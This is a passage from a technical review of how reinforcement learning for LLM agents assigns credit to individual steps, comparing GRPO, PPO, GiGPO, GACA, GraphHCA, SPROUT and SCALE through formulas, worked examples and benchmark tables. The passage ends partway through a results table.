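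The benefit in training was much smaller. With no routine steps, both methods needed 76 to 78 updates to reach an average reward of 0.9. At a density of 1 in 51, attempt-level credit needed about 225 updates and step-level credit about 102, a factor of roughly 2 rather than 17. The first experiment could calculate the exact value of each situation, while the second estimated it by playing on from every visited point 8 times. Those extra runs don't count as updates, and an attempt at the lowest density, which has 204 steps, required about 1,600 of them. The experiment therefore shows that better credit reduces the number of updates, but not that estimating it this way saves computation.

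### When the critic is wrong

A real critic makes errors, and these put noise back into the routine steps. If the errors average to zero and add variance $\sigma^2$ per step to the update, the advantage of step-level credit becomes:

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{step}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{attempt}}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

Leaving out the constants, the 40-step example gives these values:

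| Variance from critic error ($\sigma^2$) | Advantage of step-level credit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 |

Once $\sigma^2$ is well above $\rho$, a lower decision density no longer helps. A critic can therefore help most on tasks with few critical steps, but it also has to be most accurate there. The formula leaves out systematic errors, which can point the update in the wrong direction and don't average out over more attempts.

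Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on LLM agents, and no one has yet measured the decision density of real agent tasks. Decision density would also change during training, because whether a step is routine depends on the actions the current policy might take. They suggest estimating it by trying alternative actions at a sample of steps and checking whether the final results change.

### Why some estimates are much larger

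Zhang argues that attempt-level credit becomes less informative as attempts grow longer. Suppose an attempt with one critical step grows from 1 step to 100. The average update stays the same but its variance grows about 100-fold, so the agent needs about 100 times as many attempts to compensate. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes 100 times worse if it is defined as the squared signal divided by the variance, but only 10 times worse under Pernot and Retault's definition, which divides by the standard deviation.

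Motwani and colleagues' ratio is also squared, but it measures a different effect. In their model, a longer task weakens the average update, while in Pernot and Retault's analysis the average update keeps its strength and the noise grows. Both effects can occur in a long agent task.

### Dialogue length and the group average

GRPO also adds noise by using one expected result for the whole attempt. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for agents that pursue a goal in conversation, such as persuading someone to play a board game faster. By the fifth reply, some conversations are going well and others badly. PPO's critic can predict a different result in each case, while GRPO subtracts an average that doesn't depend on how the conversation has gone.

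Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success in half of the conversations at that point and a 10% chance in the other half. A correct critic subtracts 0.9 or 0.1 from the reward, and the expected square of the result is 0.09. GRPO subtracts 0.5 in both cases, which raises the expected square to 0.09 + 0.4², or 0.25, about 2.8 times as large. In the conversations with a 90% chance of success, even a poor reply usually gets a positive advantage.

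GRPO's extra noise adds up over the replies, so its total variance grows with the length of the conversation, but so does PPO's. If every reply resembled the one in the example, GRPO would have 2.8 times the variance of PPO after 5 replies and still 2.8 times after 50. *SocialRL* concludes that the relative gap can grow, shrink or stay the same as conversations get longer.

This seems to conflict with Pernot and Retault's result, in which the gap keeps growing as routine steps are added, but the two analyses use the critic differently. In the *SocialRL* analysis, the advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted before the reply, so a routine reply still gets credit or blame for everything that happens later. Pernot and Retault compare the expected result after an action with the expected result before it. These are equal for a routine step, so the step adds no noise.

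When talking to GPT-5.5 in the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO achieved its goal 9.9 percentage points more often than one trained with GRPO. Both were trained with the same rewards, which included scores for individual replies, so the experiment did not test a single late reward. It also did not establish that lower variance caused the difference.

### Variance and collapse

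Noisy updates can make training collapse as well as slow it down. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics. Methods with a group average improved for hundreds of updates and then collapsed, and the size of the update surged at the same moment. They attribute the surge to the variance of $A\sum_t u_t$, because the sum behaves like a random walk that spreads further with every token, and the late reward multiplies the whole sum.

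Attempts in the same group contribute very different amounts of this noise. Li and colleagues therefore replace the group average with a weighted one. At token $t$, each attempt's weight is the noise it has accumulated so far:

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i W_t^{(i)} R_i}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}, \qquad W_t^{(i)} = \sum_{j \le t} \|u_j^{(i)}\|^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the final reward of attempt $i$, and $u_j$ now refers to single tokens. Suppose a group has one success with a weight of 3 and one failure with a weight of 1. The ordinary average reward is 0.5, while the weighted average is 0.75. Using the weighted average changes the advantages from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.25 and −0.75, so the success, which is the noisier attempt, gets the advantage with the smaller magnitude. The total noise, which is the sum of each weight times its squared advantage, falls from 1 to 0.75.

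Calculating $\|u_j\|^2$ exactly would take a separate pass through the model for every token. The method instead approximates it from probabilities the model has already produced, as $1 - 2\pi(y_j) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $y_j$ is the chosen token and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. With two equally likely tokens, this is 0.5. If the model gave the chosen token a 99% probability, it is about 0.0002. Such small values are also why nearly automatic steps add little noise in Pernot and Retault's analysis.

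With groups of 4 attempts, the method performed as well as ordinary training with groups of 32, used over 65% fewer tokens, and kept training stable. This is better evidence than the surge alone that variance contributes to collapse, because the researchers changed the variance and the collapse went away. However, the tasks were single answers and reasoning with tools, not agent tasks of 40 steps or more. The method also doesn't find the critical steps, because the changes in its advantages during an attempt depend on how uncertain the model has been, not on what each step achieved.

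### The "echo trap" has a different cause

In *RAGEN*, agents training on a gambling task first reasoned about it in varied ways but later repeated the same fixed phrases, and their performance fell. Wang and colleagues named this the "echo trap". They suggest that training over-amplified shortcuts the model already had by rewarding phrases that happened to work and suppressing exploration, and they compare it to the loss of variety in models trained on their own output. Papers on long tasks sometimes cite the echo trap as a consequence of delayed rewards, but *RAGEN* explains it differently.

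Their results support this reading. The gambling task has only one step, so its reward isn't delayed, and training collapsed there too. PPO's critic postponed the collapse in some environments but didn't prevent it.

Whatever the cause, two measurements can warn that training is failing. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at round 40, while the average reward did not fall until round 90. The size of the update spiked at round 90 on Frozen Lake, 110 on Sokoban and 170 on the gambling task, and training rarely recovered afterward. A falling spread can also mean that the agent has mastered its tasks, so developers should check the success rate too.

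*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure that is harder to see. The agent's reasoning still varies across repeated attempts at the same task, but it no longer depends on the task. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, can stay high throughout. The paper detects the problem by checking which task in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most likely. If the reasoning has become generic, the correct task is the top match only as often as chance would predict, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 tasks. A measure based on this check correlated at +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

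The explanation in *RAGEN-2* is again that rewards differ too little. Many training objectives include a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied output. When the attempts in a group get similar rewards, the part of the update that comes from reward shrinks, but these two terms stay the same size. Measurements on tasks sorted by reward spread showed this pattern. The two terms then dominate the update and push the reasoning the same way whatever the task. *RAGEN-2* counts them as noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio isn't comparable with the others.

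With these terms in the objective, uniform groups still change the weights, which is another reason to discard those groups. *RAGEN-2* ranks tasks by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance. This improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and running code.

### Changing the weights once per attempt

The noise in $A\sum_t u_t$ comes from adding up a random direction for every step. Evolution strategies avoid the sum. Before an attempt begins, the algorithm adds a random change to all the model's weights, and the altered model then carries out the whole attempt. After $G$ such attempts, the algorithm moves the original weights toward the changes that earned high rewards:

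$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat R_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the random change in attempt $i$, $\hat R_i$ is its reward relative to the other attempts, scaled as in GRPO, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Each attempt has one random direction, however many steps it takes. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic ESOpt* that the variance of an evolution strategy therefore does not grow with the number of steps, while that of a policy gradient grows roughly in proportion to it. They assume that no single action has much influence on the reward, that the directions at different steps are nearly uncorrelated, and that both methods produce similar variation in reward. The first assumption fits poorly when a task has a few decisive steps.

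They tested the method on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The agent could fill at most one cell per step and received a reward only for a complete solution. These are the percentages of puzzles solved by a 4-billion-weight model:

| Training | 5 empty cells | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 |
| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
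| Evolution strategy, constant changes | 85.4 | 55.2 | 42.7 |
| Evolution strategy, shrinking changes | 89.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

The evolution strategy won only on the longest puzzles, as the argument predicts. PPO failed completely on those puzzles, apparently because its critic couldn't learn from so few successes. But the lead over GRPO was about 4 of the 32 test puzzles, and the researchers repeated the evaluation but not the training. Most of the lead depends on gradually shrinking the random changes during training. With changes of constant size, the method was only 2 points ahead.

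The savings in memory and time are clearer. The method doesn't calculate gradients, so training used 8.4 GB of GPU memory, the same as running the model, while GRPO used 58.9 GB. On the longest puzzles, training took 9.4 hours, compared with 19 for GRPO, even though the method used 32 attempts per update and GRPO used groups of 8. Zheng and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter web agent on four GPUs, raising its success rate from 29.5% to 36.2%.

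Evolution strategies don't work out which steps mattered. Each random change alters billions of weights at once, and few such changes are useful. With changes of a constant size, reducing the number of attempts per update from 16 to 8 cut the 4-billion-weight model's final success rate on the longest puzzles from 22.9% to 3.0%. If every altered model fails, the rewards are identical and the update is zero, as with GRPO.

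### Is a late reward a limit in principle?

Dilution is a weakness of attempt-level updates. It doesn't show that a late reward contains too little information to learn from. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a reward contains enough information for any possible algorithm to learn from. In their setting, each step has its own hidden reward, and the agent sees only a noisy total at the end.

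Their first result is encouraging. They give an algorithm that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after roughly

$$\frac{C\,d\,T^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts. $T$ is the number of steps, and $d$ measures the complexity of the functions the algorithm uses to model rewards and values. $C$, the coverability, measures how differently the available policies can behave. It is small if one fixed mixture of situations and actions gives reasonable weight to everything that any of the policies is likely to do. The result also requires that the chosen functions can represent the true rewards and values, and remain adequate during the algorithm's intermediate calculations.

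Under these conditions, the guarantee for learning from one late reward is worse by only a factor of about $T$ than that of a known algorithm that receives every step's reward. A 40-step task might therefore need up to 40 times as many attempts, but it is still learnable. The late-reward algorithm searches for step rewards and values that together fit all the totals seen so far. Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail entirely, because the agent may get stuck where it collects no informative data. In its general form, the joint search takes too much computation for a language model, but a simpler version works when the environment responds predictably to each action.

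For the second result, Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the agent knows exactly how the environment responds to its actions. With a reward after each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$, even though the first reward is delayed by just one step. This doesn't contradict the first result, because the per-step method succeeds here by using the mathematical form of the rewards, which the total hides, rather than by relying on low coverability.

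Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask what an algorithm can learn from a fixed collection of attempts. When the goal is to maximize the sum of the step rewards, and the collection covers the best policy's actions well, about $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with one label each are both sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. The known minimum with a label for every step is $T^3/\varepsilon^2$. The difficult case is a fixed chain of situations with two actions at each, so the researchers attribute the extra factor of $T$ purely to squeezing many rewards into one number. (The exponents in the two papers aren't directly comparable, since Ren and Xie let the total reward grow with the number of steps and Chen and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1.)

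Many agent tasks don't reward a sum, however. When one wrong step ruins the attempt, Ren and Xie prove that the number of attempts needed can grow as $2^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, even if the collection contains plenty of examples of each correct action. The examples don't help because the correct actions almost never occur together in one attempt, and all other attempts are labeled as failures. With 40 steps, their bound requires about 275 billion attempts to get within one eighth of the best success rate.

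That bound applies to a fixed collection of attempts. An agent that trains online can change which attempts it makes, and a curriculum can keep the number of uncertain steps small.

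## Crediting steps by comparing attempts

Attempts at the same task often reach the same situation. If the agent clicks a product on a web page in one attempt and succeeds, but goes from that page to the next one in another attempt and fails, the outcomes are evidence about which click was better. An algorithm can collect this evidence from existing attempts, without training a critic or prompting a judge.

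### Grouping identical states

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called GiGPO. Like GRPO, it starts with a group of complete attempts at one task and gives each attempt an advantage $A^E$ based on its final reward. It then searches the attempts for identical states, such as the same web page, and forms a smaller group from all the actions the agent took in each state. An attempt that returns to a state contributes an action from each visit.

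For each action, GiGPO calculates a discounted return:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With only a final reward, the return shrinks by 5% for every step between the action and the end, so a quick route to success scores higher than a slow one. The step advantage compares this return with the others from the same state $s$:

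$$A^S = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(\text{returns from } s)}{F}$$

$F$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or 1. The final advantage is $A^E + \omega A^S$. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 without tuning it.

Suppose three attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. Attempt A clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item, chooses a size and buys it. Attempt B goes to the next page and never finds the product. Attempt C clicks the first item immediately, chooses a size and buys it. With a reward of 1 for success and $F = 1$, the four actions on the results page get these values:

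| Action | Discounted return | Step advantage | Attempt advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: second item | 0.81 | +0.16 | +0.33 | +0.49 |
| A: first item | 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.58 |
| B: next page | 0 | −0.65 | −0.67 | −1.32 |
| C: first item | 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.58 |

GRPO would give both of attempt A's clicks +0.33. GiGPO ranks the right click above the wrong one, but only through the discount, and the wrong click still gets +0.49 because the agent recovered from it. GiGPO still credits or blames each action for everything that happened later in its attempt, so much of the noise remains when the group is small.

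Feng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights for 150 rounds, using groups of 8 attempts. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three random seeds:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, $F$ = standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
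| GiGPO, $F$ = 1 | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The better version of GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 14 points, and removing either kind of advantage lowered the results substantially. The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds of a training round that lasted about 363 seconds, or roughly 0.15%. (The paper's figure of under 0.002% appears to be a fraction with a percent sign added.)

### Mixing the two levels according to surprise

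GiGPO combines the two advantages in the same proportion at every step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead varies the proportion according to how unlikely the agent's response was. The method, GACA, first averages the negative log-probability of the response's tokens:

$$H_t = -\frac{1}{|a_t|}\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_t^j \mid h_t, a_t^{<j})$$

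Here $|a_t|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $a_t^j$ is the $j$-th one. Dividing $H_t$ by its average over the attempt gives a surprise score $c_t$, which sets the share $\lambda_t$ of step-level credit:

$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1), \qquad A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E + \lambda_t A^S$$

A response of average surprise gets a share of 0.75. At twice the average, the attempt-level advantage drops out.

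The reasoning is that a surprising response suggests the policy was choosing among different actions. If those actions lead to different results, attempt-level credit hides more of the differences between steps, and step-level credit justifies its extra noise. But the response includes the agent's reasoning, so unusual wording can raise the score even when the action was never in doubt. Different actions can also lead to the same result, as at the routine steps that lower decision density. To test whether surprise indicates a choice among actions, the researchers sampled 32 new responses in each of 64 situations. Two responses to the same situation contained different actions 17.9% of the time in the more surprising situations and 10.4% of the time in the less surprising ones. This doesn't establish that the choice of action affected the outcome.

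GACA solved 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 81.0% of WebShop tasks with a 1.5-billion-weight model, and 98.2% and 83.6% with a 7-billion-weight one. Controls with the smaller model on ALFWorld help to locate the source of the gain:

| Share of step-level credit | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 at every step | 85.9 |
| 0.5 at every step | 93.1 |
| 0.75 at every step | 92.4 |
| 1 at every step | 84.6 |
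| Varied by surprise | 96.9 |
| Same scores, shuffled within each attempt | 88.5 |

Shuffling the scores made the results worse than a constant share did, so it matters which steps get the larger shares. But the method beat the best constant share by only about 5 of the 128 test tasks. The researchers also chose, from many checkpoints, the one that scored best on the evaluation tasks, and the spread they report comes from testing one trained model repeatedly.

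The control with no step-level credit scored 13 points above the 72.8% that Feng and colleagues reported for GRPO, probably because training ran for up to 300 updates instead of 150 and the researchers selected the best checkpoint. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point lead over GRPO therefore does not come from step-level credit. GACA adds only 0.09 seconds to a round of about 372 seconds because it reuses probabilities that the policy update already needs.

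### Comparing success rates at successive states

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, address the problem of the wrong click that earned credit from a later recovery. They start from hindsight credit assignment, an older idea in which an action deserves credit if it is more common in successful attempts than in attempts overall. Let $q(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ be the same probability among attempts that go on to succeed. Bayes' rule gives:

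$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{q(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

$\Phi(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$, and $s'$ is the state the action leads to. The last step assumes that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. It also assumes that the chance of success depends only on the current state, not on the history or the number of steps left. HCAPO, a related method, estimates the ratio with an extra pass through the model, while GraphHCA needs only one number per state.

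To estimate that number, GraphHCA merges identical states from all the attempts into one graph and counts how often the agent took each action. It then solves:

$$\hat\Phi(s) = \gamma \sum_a \hat q(a \mid s)\, \hat\Phi(s'_a)$$

The value is 1 at the goal and 0 at a failure, $\hat q$ is the observed frequency of each action, and $\gamma$ is again 0.95. The credit for a step is $\log\hat\Phi(s') - \log\hat\Phi(s)$, with $\hat\Phi$ kept at or above 0.01 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

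Suppose a fourth shopper, attempt D, clicks the first item but buys the wrong size. Two of the three visits to the first item's page now end in success, so its value is 2/3 if we ignore the discount. On the results page, three of the five clicks lead to the first item, one leads to the second item and back, and one leads to failure. The value of the results page therefore satisfies $\Phi = \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac15\Phi$, which gives 1/2. The ratios are:

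- 4/3 for clicking the first item
- 1 for clicking the second item
- 0 for going to the next page
- 3/2 for then choosing the right size, and 0 for the wrong one

Attempt D's click on the first item gets the same step credit as the other two. GiGPO would have given the click a return of zero, the same as going to the next page, because the attempt later failed.

GraphHCA then standardizes the credits among the actions from each state and adds the attempt-level advantage. Standardizing preserves the ranking but moves the zero point. In the example, clicking the second item didn't change the chance of success, but it gets a step advantage of +0.37 because going to the next page was so much worse.

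Zhu and colleagues compared the methods after 150 updates. GraphGPO is an earlier method that uses the same kind of graph but credits steps for shortening the path to the goal. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1 | 64.1 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO | 89.5 | 74.2 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| GraphGPO | 91.0 | 81.3 | 94.1 | 82.0 |
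| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 82.4 |

GraphHCA was clearly ahead on ALFWorld with the smaller model, but it barely differed from GraphGPO on WebShop. An ablation supports averaging over continuations. Valuing each state by its best observed continuation instead lowered the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's. The best continuation can make a state look promising even if most attempts from there fail. On Sokoban, where a 3-billion-parameter model saw the puzzle as an image, GraphHCA solved 84.0% of puzzles, compared with 81.6% for GraphGPO and 79.0% for GiGPO. GraphHCA's calculations took about 0.14 seconds per round, or 0.062% of the round's total time.

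GACA scores slightly higher on ALFWorld with both models and on WebShop with the larger one, and slightly lower on WebShop with the smaller one. But the differences in training length and checkpoint selection make a direct comparison unreliable. Baseline scores also vary widely between papers. GRPO's WebShop score with a 7-billion-weight model is 66.1% in Feng and colleagues' table and 75.4% in Zhu and colleagues', a gap as large as the improvement originally reported for GiGPO.

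### When states rarely repeat

ALFWorld suits these methods because it describes each place in a few lines of fixed text. *GAGPO* (2026) found that only 4.7% to 7.0% of GiGPO's steps in ALFWorld had no match. *PGPO* (2026) found that 3.2% had no match and that 81% of actions were in groups of 8 or more.

Some of these matches come from poor behavior. Feng and colleagues attribute the largest groups early in training to invalid actions and loops. Such groups became less common as the agent improved. By round 140, most groups contained 6 to 8 actions, which they interpret as a sign that all 8 attempts were behaving consistently. If the attempts also take the same action, comparing them provides little information.

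A coding agent's state includes every file it has changed, so two attempts may never match again after their first edits. A state that occurs only once has a step advantage of zero, so GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO there. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones. *PGPO* tried this with a text-similarity threshold of 0.9, and GiGPO then solved 88.0% and 84.8% of tasks on ALFWorld's two test sets. But exact matching already works in ALFWorld, so these results are little evidence of how well similarity matching would work in environments where exact matching fails.

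*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) adapts matching to conversations in which an agent makes bookings. Before each action, the agent fills in a structured summary of the situation. Two steps match if they have the same pending task, the same set of known details and the same type of result from the last tool call. The values of those details can differ, so a conversation about a Friday booking can match one about a Sunday booking. The method keeps a group of matching steps only if they come from at least 3 of the 8 attempts. Because matching relies on the agent's own summaries, two steps can match even when those summaries are wrong.

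### When a comparison measures a step's effect

Looser matching provides more comparisons, but the matched attempts may differ in ways that affect both the next action and the result. Suppose a household agent stands at a table, and the observation doesn't show whether it is holding the mug it needs. It usually goes to the coffee machine and succeeds if it has the mug, but keeps searching and often fails if it doesn't. Comparing these attempts would credit the walk to the coffee machine with a success that came from finding the mug, and would discourage the agent from searching when it needs to.

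Zhang proves that such a comparison can leave even the sign of an action's effect undetermined. In the proof, a hidden condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the recorded text is the same in both cases. The agent takes action 1 when the condition is 1 and action 0 when it is 0, and it always succeeds. Two explanations fit this record equally well:

- Action 1 always works, and action 0 works only when the condition is 0. Always taking action 1 would then give a success rate half a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than always taking action 0.
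- Action 0 always works, and action 1 works only when the condition is 1. Always taking action 1 would then give a success rate half a point lower.

More data of the same kind can't settle the question, because both explanations predict exactly the same record.

The proof depends on the action being linked to something the text leaves out. If the compared attempts match on everything the policy saw, random sampling alone decides which action each one takes, and the difference in results reflects the action's average effect. GiGPO doesn't match on everything the policy saw. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the prompt also contained the step number and the two previous observations and actions, any of which could influence the next action. HGPO, another successor to GiGPO, reduces this problem by accounting for shared history when it groups steps.

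Zhang's other proposition describes a comparison that does measure an effect. The researcher restores the exact state before a step, runs the original action in one copy and a reference action $a'$ in another, and lets the policy finish both attempts. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{original action}) - R(a') \mid \text{same restored state}\right]$$

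Both copies must use the same policy for later steps, the same step limit, the same scoring and the same treatment of randomness. The result depends on these choices. For example, opening the right file is valuable only if the policy can fix the bug from there.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If one action leads to success 50% of the time and another 30%, the true difference is 0.2, but an estimate from 8 continuations of each has a standard error of 0.24. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 46 continuations of each.

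### Restarting from a saved state

VinePPO, which Zhang describes, applies this idea to mathematical reasoning. It returns to intermediate points in a solution, samples several continuations from each, and uses their average reward in place of a critic's prediction. This takes much more computation for an agent. Sampling one extra continuation from every step of a 40-step attempt adds 820 steps, about 20 times the length of the original attempt. SLATE reduces the computation by sampling only the next step and having a judge score it.

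An agent's environment also has to return to its earlier state, and giving the model the old text doesn't restore it. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), a coding agent kept its progress in a database outside the code repository. Agents that resumed from a snapshot of the whole machine solved the task in 4 of 5 attempts, while those that resumed from the source files alone solved it in none. But on another task, a compressed record of the source code could work better than a full snapshot. Searching from snapshots didn't generally help on the benchmark tasks tested, partly because it split the budget among branches and sometimes started from misleading points.

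For simulated robots and Atari games, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also restores two easily overlooked pieces of state, the random-number generator and the count of elapsed steps. Remote services are harder to restore. *Belayer* (2026) is a system for recovering interrupted training, but its guarantee does not cover services that the agent can modify. *Planarian* (2026) records actions that would undo each remote change, but some changes, such as sending an email, cannot truly be reversed.

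*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made restarting practical for long coding tasks. It saves the agent's context and the changes to the disk after every step. It bans background processes, so it doesn't need to save the computer's memory. For each task, the agent makes two attempts from the beginning, then continues each one three times from a saved point. If both original attempts fail, the same model reads the test feedback, chooses where to restart and writes the first new step.

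They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, with these results:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (%) | DeepSWE (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 | — |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 3.77 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 | 2.28 |

SPROUT beat GRPO by an average of 13.9 points and cut the time per update by 39.5%, since the continuations didn't repeat the earlier steps. GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks.

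Better credit for individual steps probably explains only part of this gain. When at least one original attempt succeeds, SPROUT compares the rewards of all 8 attempts, not just those of the continuations from one saved point. When both original attempts fail, the first new step comes from a model that has seen the test results, so it isn't a fair sample of what the agent would normally do. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks in one attempt and 85.8% with SPROUT. Restarting from saved points without the suggested first step raised the rate to only 49.6%.

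## Crediting steps with learned estimates

Crediting steps by comparing attempts works only if the attempts pass through the same situation or the environment can return to it. A trained model avoids this limit because it can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Several methods use such a model, or the policy's own probabilities, to turn the final outcome into credit for individual steps without using a judge to score any of them.

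### How a critic learns from final outcomes

A critic learns from finished attempts to predict the final reward. A 40-step attempt supplies 40 training examples, each pairing the history up to one step with a target of 1 if the attempt succeeded or 0 if it failed. Training reduces the squared difference between prediction and target. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time after opening the right file, the best prediction at that point is 0.6, even though every target is 0 or 1.

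PPO turns these predictions into credit by looking at how they change from step to step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$V(h_t)$ is the prediction before step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount. After the last step, $V$ is zero. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later changes count toward the current step.

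Suppose the critic predicts 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 before the last three steps of an attempt that succeeds and earns a reward of 1. Without a discount, the advantages with $\lambda = 0$ are the changes from each prediction to the next, and finally to the reward: +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, they are the final reward minus each prediction: +0.8, +0.4 and +0.5. When $\lambda$ is low, the advantages depend more on the critic getting small changes right. Raising it adds noise from later steps.

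### Why critics are unreliable far from the end

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether PPO's critic can rank actions. They took histories from household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping tasks (WebShop), sampled several next actions for each, and let the policy finish the task several times after each action. They ranked the actions by average result and compared the critic's ranking with this reference. They then sorted the histories into thirds by the number of steps remaining.

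The critic's predictions explained less of the variation in results at steps further from the end of the episode. It also ranked pairs of actions less accurately at those steps, and in the furthest third its rankings were close to chance. The rankings improved unevenly during training, while the critic's error fell at first and later rose.

One reason is that early actions often change the chance of success only slightly. The paper proves that if a prediction of success is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the resulting credit ranks two actions correctly on average when their true success rates differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. A critic with errors of up to 0.05 can therefore fail to distinguish an action that succeeds 12% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time. The 40 histories from an attempt also provide less information than 40 independent examples would, because they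 all share one outcome.

The test may overstate the decline. The reference ranking comes from a limited number of continuations, so when two actions are nearly equal, their order depends largely on chance. Even a perfect critic would then agree with the reference only slightly more than half the time.

### Adding a prediction of success

To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues give the critic a second output. Their method, SCALE, keeps the prediction of future reward, $V$, and adds a prediction $P$ of the probability that the task will succeed. The training loss, averaged over steps, is:

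$$\left(V(h_t) - G_t\right)^2 + \eta\,\text{BCE}(P(h_t), S)$$

$G_t$ is the reward that followed, $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\eta$ balances the two parts. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is $-\log P$ after a success and $-\log(1-P)$ after a failure, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

The two outputs have different targets when the reward includes discounts, penalties or partial scores. With an undiscounted pass-or-fail reward, they have the same target, so any benefit of having both must come from learning that target better.

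SCALE credits a step for raising the predicted chance of success. It uses the same weighted sum as PPO, with $P(h_{t+1}) - P(h_t)$ in place of $\delta_t$, no discount, and the actual outcome as the last prediction. It then adds this success credit $A^S$ to PPO's advantage $A^V$:

$$A_t = A^V_t + \beta\,c\,A^S_t$$

The factor $\beta$ is fixed, while $c$ depends on how well $P$ predicted the outcomes in the current batch. SCALE calculates $c$ by multiplying two measures, after setting negative values to zero. The first compares the mean squared error of $P$ with that of a constant guess equal to the batch's success rate. The second is the share of the variation in outcomes that $P$ explains.

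If half the histories come from successes, the constant guess has an error of 0.25. If $P$ has an error of 0.15, the first measure is $1 - 0.15/0.25 = 0.4$. The second measure is also 0.4 if the predictions are neither too high nor too low on average, so $c$ is 0.16. If $P$ does no better than the constant guess, $c$ is zero and only PPO's advantage remains.

This weight protects against periods of training when the critic predicts poorly overall, but not against poor predictions at steps far from the end of an episode. It is a single number for the whole batch, so accurate predictions near the end can hide poor ones near the start. A critic can also get a high weight by predicting which tasks are easy, even if it can't rank actions within a task.

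With a 7-billion-weight model, SCALE solved 97.4% of household tasks and 83.8% of shopping tasks, compared with 94.5% and 79.7% for the best competing methods. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use, BFCL-v4 and AppWorld, and removed parts of the method. These are the average scores over four attempts per task, in percent:

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
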